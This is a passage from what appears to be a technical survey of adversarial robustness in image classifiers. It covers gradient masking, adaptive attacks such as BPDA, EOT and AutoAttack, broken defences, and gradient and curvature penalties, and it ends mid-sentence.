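Attack-based training owed much of its standing in 2018 to an audit published that February. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed without a mathematical proof to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks, of the kind each paper claimed to withstand, broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

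Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. A network trained on one-step attacks also masks its gradient, but it learns to do so during training.

| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 0.031 | 0% |
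| Input transformations | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | $L_2$ | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | $L_2$ | 55% |
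| Training on PGD attacks | None found | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 0.015 | 15% |

The two defences that held up both train on attacks. Athalye and colleagues reduced the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues to 47% accuracy, about what its developers had reported. The cascade method, which also trains on attacks made on an earlier network, held up because its developers had claimed little. They had run a strong attack themselves and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit where the PGD-trained network kept more than 70%.

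### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because a step in the defence has no usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of 1s and 0s. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six 1s followed by four 0s. Raising the pixel to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 turns the first 0 into a 1. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

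Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker get around a defence that includes a step with no useful gradient. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, then replaces that step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the function that replaces each switch rises gradually with the pixel value. Many other defences only clean up the image, so their output is close to their input and the attacker can use a derivative of 1. Suppose a defence rounds pixels to the nearest tenth, turning 0.66 into 0.7. The attacker computes the network's gradient at 0.7 and applies it to the original 0.66. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many iterations the attack still finds adversarial examples. If the attacker also uses the smooth function on the forward pass, the attack works far worse, or not at all.

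The paper that introduced thermometer encoding tested it with a version of PGD built to attack it, and reported 50% accuracy with ordinary training and 80% with attack-based training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. PGD training without the encoding achieves well over 30%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare it for a better one.

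The input transformations included JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. Their designers reported over 60% accuracy for the best one. An attack using BPDA, with gradients averaged over random draws for the randomized transformations, reduced that to zero.

Local intrinsic dimensionality is on the list even though it was proposed for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. It measures how an input's internal representation lies relative to its nearest neighbours. The audit defeated a detector based on this measure without targeting it. Adversarial examples made to fool the classifier with high confidence passed the detector 97% of the time, against 98% for ordinary images.

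### Random gradients and stochastic activation pruning

Some defences draw random numbers each time they classify an image. The gradient then changes from one run to the next, and a single gradient partly reflects the luck of that draw. The attacker's answer is to average over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Write $f(x, r)$ for the classifier's output on image $x$ when the defence draws the random numbers $r$. The attacker draws $n$ sets of them and follows the average gradient

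$$g = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_n)\Big)$$

The noise in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 draws cut it to a tenth of its value for a single draw. The attacker needs to know how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) is a variant of dropout that runs at test time. Dropout removes every unit with the same probability, while SAP is more likely to keep units with large outputs. For a layer with outputs $h_1, \dots, h_a$, it works as follows.

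1. Give each unit a probability proportional to the size of its output, $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$.
2. Draw units $r$ times with these probabilities, allowing repeats.
3. Set every unit that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each remaining output by its chance of surviving, $1 - (1 - p_j)^r$, so that the average over many runs equals the original output.

If a layer has outputs 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the defence makes four draws, the first unit has a 0.94 probability of surviving, and its output becomes 5.3 if it does. Each of the last two has a 0.34 probability of surviving, and its output becomes 2.9 if it does. A unit with an output of 0.001 would survive about once in 2,500 runs, and the defence would then multiply its output by about 2,500.

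Because the averages stay the same, a defender can add SAP to a finished network without retraining it. The SAP paper tested it on a ResNet-20 against attacks that took small gradient steps, averaging each gradient over ten draws, and against attacks made on the same network without SAP. Budgets here are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Network and attack | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
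|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SAP, attacked directly | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| With SAP, attacked directly | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| With SAP, examples from the network without it | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

The last two rows should have raised suspicion, because an attacker who ignored SAP did much better than one who accounted for it. The designers correctly attributed this to direct attacks on SAP being noisier and needing more computation, but that means the 76.7% figure came from a weak attack.

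Athalye and colleagues also averaged over ten draws per step. They reduced SAP's accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255) and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the defended network was wrong all ten times, accuracy at 0.031 stayed below 10%.

Athalye and colleagues' explanation for the original result is incomplete. They write that the designers had taken only a single gradient step, but the SAP paper reports the multi-step attack in the table above, with the same ten draws, so averaging alone can't account for the difference. The original attack took only four steps at a budget of 4, while the audit's attacks generally ran for at least 100. They also had to repair the gradient computation, because the defence divides by numbers very close to zero, as with the unit whose output is 0.001. Either change could have mattered more than the averaging.

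*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes "defensive dropout", which removes units at random during both training and use, possibly at different rates. The designers of stochastic activation pruning (SAP) found that leaving dropout on during the attack helped no more than training with it. They suspected that training with dropout teaches a network to compute nearly the same thing whichever units are removed, which leaves little randomness to confuse an attacker.

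The other random defence in the audit resized each ImageNet picture by a random amount and then added random zero padding around it. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and positions and measured 32.8% accuracy. They called an attack using more sizes and positions "computationally impossible". The audit used EOT to sample from the whole range, which reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

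### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both try to move an attacked image back towards images that are likely under a generative model, and then classify the result. Moving the image takes many rounds of computation, each using the output of the previous one. Backpropagating through all of them is like backpropagating through an extremely deep network, and the gradient vanishes or explodes.

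The third counter-method avoids the loop by a change of variables. Defense-GAN looks for a code $z$ whose generated image $G(z)$ is closest to the input, and classifies that image. An attacker can search over $z$ directly, minimising

$$\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong. The adversarial example is then itself an output of the generator, so a perfect version of the defence would leave it alone. This search always succeeded against that idealised defence, with changes about 46% longer than an undefended network needed.

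The attack failed against the real Defense-GAN, which finds the closest generated image only approximately, with errors large enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. This is the audit's partial break, and the remaining protection comes from the defence not working as its designers intended. BPDA also worked against PixelDefend, reducing its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an attack-trained network gave no more robustness than attack training alone.

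### Dropout as an alarm

A defender can also use randomness to detect adversarial inputs and reject them. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left dropout on at test time, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the output probabilities $y_t$ varied:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y_t \rVert_2^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t \Big\rVert_2^2$$

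If every run gives the same probabilities, $U$ is zero. If half the runs give (0.9, 0.1) and the other half give (0.1, 0.9), $U$ is 0.32. Papernot and McDaniel used a similar measure of spread in their revised version of distillation. Feinman and colleagues combined $U$ with a measure of how close the image was to the training data. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, the combination scored 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

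Their own results suggest a way to get past the dropout measure. Most attacks raised the uncertainty of most images. But when an attack kept going well beyond the point of misclassification, uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of CIFAR-10 images, because the network gives a consistent wrong answer for an image deep inside the wrong class.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested this detector and nine others. It caught 75% of examples from their standard $L_2$ attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, although that attack did not take the detector into account. Their first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an extra class to avoid, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The constant $c$ was again the problem, because the detector computes $U$ from probabilities rather than logits.

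They then removed the detector from the objective. They sampled several copies of the network, each with a fixed dropout pattern, and minimised the sum of the ordinary attack losses over all of them. If every copy confidently predicts the attacker's class, other dropout patterns probably will too, so the uncertainty is low even though the attack doesn't minimise it directly. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

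But the attack needed larger changes to the images. Their average $L_2$ length rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten methods that was "not completely broken". Fooling all the copies of the network at once is about as hard as making examples that transfer to an unseen network. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were still invisible, but their average length was more than twice the $L_2$ budget of 0.5 that RobustBench later adopted, so the detector might still have been somewhat useful under a fixed budget of that size.

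### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester distrust an attack, because they could not occur if the attack worked properly.

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. Thermometer encoding showed this, with 67% accuracy under transferred examples and 80% under its designers' white-box attack. So did SAP.
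- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success. The attacker could simply replace the picture. An unlimited attack on Defense-GAN fooled the weakest version on only 30% of images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't produce many more errors.

Researchers still run into these signs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers for paper ballots and found that one multi-step attack left a network with 16% accuracy even when every pixel could take any value. The researchers recognised the problem and improved the attack before drawing conclusions. Passing all five checks doesn't prove a defence is sound, and Athalye and colleagues say the list may not cover every case of masking.

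### Thirteen more defences

Researchers quickly adopted the advice to test against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no published defence was tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences, most of them tested with some adaptive attack, and got past every one using existing techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken another defence, without adjusting it to their own.

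The simplest case is an ensemble of networks trained to assign different probabilities to the incorrect classes. Its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.01.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
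| A different attack, starting from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Nothing in this defence hid the gradient. The original attack had just stopped too early.

Another defence masked gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image changed which units were active and made the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with attack-based training. As with thermometer encoding, attack-based training was more robust without the addition.

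A third defence replaced the usual training loss with one based on distances. Its logits resembled those of a distilled network, with the largest near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had made attacks work against distillation, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. The defence classifies an image by finding the nearest of ten target points, so the team attacked that distance directly and reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

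One group built an ensemble around error-correcting codes and reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn any picture grey, so the result should have warned them that their attack was failing. But because accuracy fell as the budget grew, they concluded that the defence was not masking gradients. Their implementation passed its outputs through an exponential function and then through logarithms, which made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing these steps and changing the loss cut accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to under 5%.

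Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly disputes this. For each defence, its program searches through combinations of known attack components, which people still have to supply. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the standard automatic test, and on the others it did about as well.

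### AutoAttack

That standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020. They wanted a test that a defender could not weaken by choosing bad settings, as had happened with the ensemble above. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and check progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far. The number of steps is the only setting, and AutoAttack fixes it at 100.

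The two versions differ in the loss. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio,

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 10, 6 and 1, with the first class correct, it equals −4/9. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −4/9, so a defence cannot hide by inflating its logits as a distilled network does. The Carlini–Wagner loss would change from −4 to −400. (AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the ratio and tries nine wrong classes in turn.)

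The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image, checks the model's scores after each and keeps the changes that help.

The mixture matters because each attack fails badly on some defences. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version and 35.82% under Square Attack, but 0.00% under the other two. Across 49 models, the cross-entropy version left accuracy up to 89 points higher than the best attack did, and Square Attack up to 70 points higher, but the version with the logit ratio was always within 12 points. For defences that use randomness, Croce and Hein average each gradient over 20 runs. They got a lower accuracy than the original paper in all nine such cases, by more than ten points in seven of them.

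Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, not a conclusive one. AutoAttack has also made results comparable. By 2022 the RobustBench ranking, which uses it, covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Defences that scored well and then failed

The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" is an example of how much a fixed test can miss. It stacks copies of each image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random alterations, and classifies the stack using several layers of the network at once. Its designers, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, without any attack-based training. As further evidence of robustness, they noted that an unlimited attack aimed at "cat" produced something that looked like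 a cat, which often happens with robust networks and seldom with others.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
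| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy with simple averaging of layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging the gradient over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single gain came from changing how the defence combines its layers. It rescales their scores and takes the third-highest for each class, rather than the average, and this masked the gradient. Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy that used a plain average, then tried the resulting images on the real defence.

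They also ran a check that could have shown beforehand that the test was weak. A tester retrains the last layer of the defended network so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. An adequate attack should find them all, but the one used in the original evaluation found 60%.

In the first version of their report, the attackers mistakenly measured the allowed change afresh at each stage of the attack, which permitted changes up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the corrected attack still broke the defence. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

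Some recent defences have held up under testing so far. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that pass an image through a compression model before classifying it, to try to remove the attack. One showed ordinary gradient masking, and adaptive attacks broke it. Two others, which reconstruct very realistic images, lost only a little accuracy, although at a budget of 16/255 there were signs that the true gradient was becoming less useful to the attacker. A stronger attack may still break them.

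*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, lists two more cases where robustness was overestimated. Tests of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, used incorrect gradients. TRADES, a popular variant of attack-based training, can mask its gradient under some training settings, so attack-based training needs checking too, although it survived the 2018 audit. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that adversarial problems in general are becoming harder to evaluate. Image classifiers are relatively easy to test, and *Auto-ART* finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent systems together. For models that take both images and text, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that combines practical robustness with provable guarantees and reasonable resource requirements.

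Averaging over randomness is still a routine part of testing. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) presents a defence that misleads attackers who see only a model's scores. The paper tests the defence with EOT and one other adaptive attack, and gives the more damaging attack's result as the main one. It also notes that averaging removes random noise from the attacker's estimate, but not a shift that the defence always makes in the same direction.

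## Penalties on input gradients and logits

Weight decay only indirectly affects how a deep network responds to small changes in an image. From 2014, several groups penalised that response directly, hoping to get the robustness of attack-based training with less computation. Some penalised the rate at which the outputs or the loss change with the pixels, and others penalised the logits. The logit penalties that took little computation failed when other researchers ran the same kind of attack for longer. Penalties on the rate of change did better once they accounted for the network's behaviour some distance from the image.

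### Why a gradient penalty resembles an attack

FGSM relies on a first-order, or straight-line, estimate of the loss. By that estimate, the worst change within an $L_\infty$ budget adds $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_1$$

For an $L_2$ attacker, the Euclidean length of the gradient replaces the sum of its absolute entries. Training on the right-hand side should therefore have much the same effect as training on FGSM examples, without having to generate them. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that gradient penalties and attack-based training, including PGD training, gave equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability.

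The approximation can also be far off, even for logistic regression. In the earlier example with 784 weights of average size 0.02, a budget of 0.25 and an image with a score of 3, the formula predicts a loss of 0.23 under attack, but the true loss is 1.26. The formula underestimates the loss because the loss is nearly flat where the classifier is confident and steepens as the attack lowers the score.

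Multiplying every weight by ten makes the problem worse.

| | Original weights | Weights ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 30 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.049 | $10^{-13}$ |
| Gradient penalty, $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$ | 0.19 | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| True loss under the worst attack | 1.26 | 9.2 |

Both models have the same decision boundary, so the same change fools them. In the model with larger weights, the penalty is nearly zero, but the loss under attack is seven times as high. A network can therefore lower a penalty on its loss gradient by becoming overconfident, as distilled networks do. Larger weights also raise the loss on misclassified images, which discourages overconfidence, but a network that fits its training images perfectly has no misclassified images. Training on attacks prevents the network from lowering its training loss this way, because overconfidence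 raises the loss on images that fool it.

A penalty therefore needs information from other points in the allowed region. It can compare gradients a finite step apart, or search for the point where the linear estimate is most wrong. A smoother network also helps, because its gradient at the image better predicts how the network behaves nearby.

### Penalties on each layer

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) first tried cleaning the images by training a separate network to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. It removed at least 90% of the errors. But when they attacked the cleaning network and the classifier together, the average distortion needed to fool one of their networks fell from 0.084 to 0.049. They concluded that robustness had to be part of the classifier's own training.

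Their deep contractive network was meant to penalise the size of the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the pixels. This took too much computation, so they penalised each layer's Jacobian separately:

$$L + \sum_{j=1}^{H+1} \lambda_j \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\rVert$$

Here $h_0$ is the image, $h_1$ to $h_H$ are the hidden layers and $h_{H+1}$ is the output. Gu and Rigazio tested the network on MNIST with the 2013 search for the smallest harmful change, simplified to use one weighting for all images. The search still succeeded on every image. Across four architectures, the average distortion rose by 8% to 27%, and the test error rose by at most half a percentage point.

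A control in the same paper, which added Gaussian noise to every layer during training, achieved most of the contractive penalty's gain. For a network with two layers of 200 units, the penalty raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.102, while the noise raised it to 0.099 with the same 2.0% test error. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

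Parseval networks, from Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, rest on a bound for the whole network. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the logits have Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ in $L_2$, an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise the cross-entropy loss by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\Lambda\,\varepsilon$. The constant can grow exponentially with depth, so Cisse and colleagues tried to keep it at or below 1 in every hidden layer. Their penalty on a weight matrix $W$ is

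$$\frac{\beta}{2} \lVert W W^\top - I \rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. After each ordinary training update they take one step to reduce it, replacing $W$ by $(1+\beta)W - \beta W W^\top W$. This acts on the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. With $\beta = 0.1$, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.4 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.54. (The real $\beta$ was 0.0003 or less, applied after every update.) Weight decay pulls all of them towards 0, while this step pulls them towards 1, so the layer keeps passing on information without magnifying changes. Where a layer adds several inputs together, a Parseval network takes a weighted average instead.

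The bound is too loose to guarantee much at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 input values has an $L_2$ length of 1.74. Even with $\Lambda = 1$, the loss could rise by up to 2.46, and a loss above 0.69 does not guarantee a correct answer. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether Parseval networks are robust.

Cisse and colleagues used only FGSM, and measured its strength as the ratio of the image's length to the length of the change. When the change was about a hundredth as long as the image, a Parseval network classified 81.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 76.6% for an ordinary network with weight decay and dropout. When it was about a forty-fifth as long, the figures were 69.1% and 67.2%. The ordinary network trained on one-step attacks scored 86.8% at the smaller change and 84.9% at the larger. Training on attacks therefore did better even in this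 test, although one-step attacks overstate the robustness of networks trained on them. Galloway and colleagues object that a one-step attack treats the loss as a straight line, so a network can score well by becoming less linear without becoming more robust.

### A penalty on the input gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the gradient of the loss directly:

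$$L + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2^2$$

Penalties on input gradients go back to a 1992 method by Drucker and Le Cun, called double backpropagation because training has to differentiate through a gradient. Papernot and colleagues rejected such penalties in 2015.

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the penalty with defensive distillation and FGSM training on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and images of letters. They tested each network on one-step adversarial examples made on itself and on each of the others. The gradient-penalised networks resisted transferred examples well, and generally did better than FGSM-trained networks at perturbation budgets above 0.3, the budget used in FGSM training. But they "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", in which the examples are made on the network itself. Their adversarial examples also fooled every other network equally well.

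The method of choosing $\lambda$ may explain part of this pattern. It was chosen to give the best accuracy on transferred FGSM examples while keeping accuracy on ordinary images at 97% or more of its usual level. But white-box attacks were stronger than transferred ones here, whereas gradient masking usually makes them weaker. The penalty had kept the gradient useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

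Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran JSMA, the saliency-map attack, with no limit on the number of changed pixels. On the MNIST network trained with a gradient penalty, many of the altered digits looked like the digit the attacker wanted, and a study with 11 people supported that impression. This suggests that fooling the network took larger or more meaningful changes, but it does not give a robust accuracy at any fixed budget.

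### Penalties on the logits

Label smoothing is the mildest of these methods. It replaces the label for the correct class with $1 - \alpha$ and divides $\alpha$ equally among the others. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\log 81$, or about 4.4. This limits the network's confidence but does not directly limit how fast the logits change with the pixels. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tested label smoothing on ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and measured 1.6% accuracy under PGD.

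Their own proposals went further, and they tested three.

- Logit squeezing adds $\lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert$ to the loss, where $z(x)$ is the vector of logits.
- Clean logit pairing adds a penalty on the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, $\lambda \lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2$. The two images usually belong to different classes.
- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version, on top of attack-based training.

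Kannan and colleagues included clean logit pairing only as a control and were surprised that it seemed to work. Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing need no attack during training, so they add almost no computation. An MNIST network trained with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise kept 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with 93.2% for attack-based training and about 25% for noise alone.

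The largest claim was for adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet, against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 and at most ten steps. It reportedly reached 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for training on a mixture of clean and PGD images and 0.7% for ordinary training.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet model. Raising the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for that model, but said that the 27.9% accuracy they had reported came from other, unreleased models.

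Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss around an image was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network and lower close to the image, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded. They also noted that the method departs from the min-max objective by keeping a loss term on clean images and by training on attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class instead of maximizing the loss.

#### More steps, larger steps and more starts

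Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods. They trained the squeezed and clean-paired networks themselves because no official versions existed. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 0.3.

| Training method | No attack | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
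|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Half clean, half PGD images | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 98.3% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. Repeated starts lowered the accuracy of PGD-trained networks too, but only by about five points.

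On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, the weak attack reversed the ranking of the two defences. Under ten steps, logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy and PGD training kept 16.0%. Under 400 steps with 100 starts, logit squeezing kept 1.7% and PGD training kept 6.7%.

Adversarial logit pairing kept a small advantage in some settings. On CIFAR-10 it scored 10.5% when added to training on half clean and half PGD images, against 7.3% without it. On a reduced version of ImageNet it added 0.2 points to PGD training but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface. Still, comparing an image with its worst allowed version sometimes helped, unlike clean pairing, which compares it with a random other image.

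*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) shows the same pattern without any penalty. It trained a six-layer CIFAR-10 network by reinforcement learning instead of the usual supervised training, and accuracy under PGD rose from about 5% to 56%. Under the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack, however, the network trained by reinforcement learning scored 16.71% and the supervised network 15.42%. The supervised network scored higher under this attack than under plain PGD, so the two tests may not have used the same settings. Reinforcement learning combined with attack-based training kept a larger lead, 36.27% against 24.87%.

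### Penalising curvature over a finite step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied how training on attacks changes the loss surface. They continued training an ordinary network on adversarial examples and measured the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Its eigenvalues, which give the curvature in different directions, shrank greatly. The loss became nearly linear around each image, so simple attacks worked nearly as well as complex ones. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the retrained network's accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20-step PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network.

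They then added the second-order term to the expansion of the loss. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $\nu$ the largest curvature and $c$ the rise in loss needed to change the answer. The shortest harmful change $r^*$ then satisfies

$$\lVert r^* \rVert_2 \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g \rVert_2^2}} - 1\right)$$

With a gradient of length 1 and $c = 0.5$, the bound is 0.5 when there is almost no curvature, 0.23 when the curvature is 10, and 0.09 when it is 100. The gradient at the image is the same in all three cases, so a penalty on the gradient alone has the same value in each.

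Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient between two points:

$$\lVert \nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The direction $z$ is the sign of the input gradient, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the length of the step. The step must be finite because many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The logits of such a network are made of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and their slopes change only where the pieces join. An infinitely small step would usually miss these joins.

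The direction must also be one of high curvature. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image were large, so a random direction would mostly cross flat parts of the surface. The gradient was a good choice because it pointed roughly along the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.43 before retraining and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

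CURE needs two backward passes per update, compared with about ten for training on a strong attack, and only 20 passes through the data when starting from an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide network trained this way had 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues had reported 87.3% and 45.8% for a PGD-trained network. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered CURE's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving it at 44.5%. Both results are what one would expect if the network's gradients reliably guide attacks. The penalty reproduced most of the effect of PGD training, which supports the view that low curvature causes much of that robustness rather than being a by-product of it.

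### Searching for the worst departure from a straight line

CURE measures bending in one direction that it guesses in advance. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched for the direction instead. They defined

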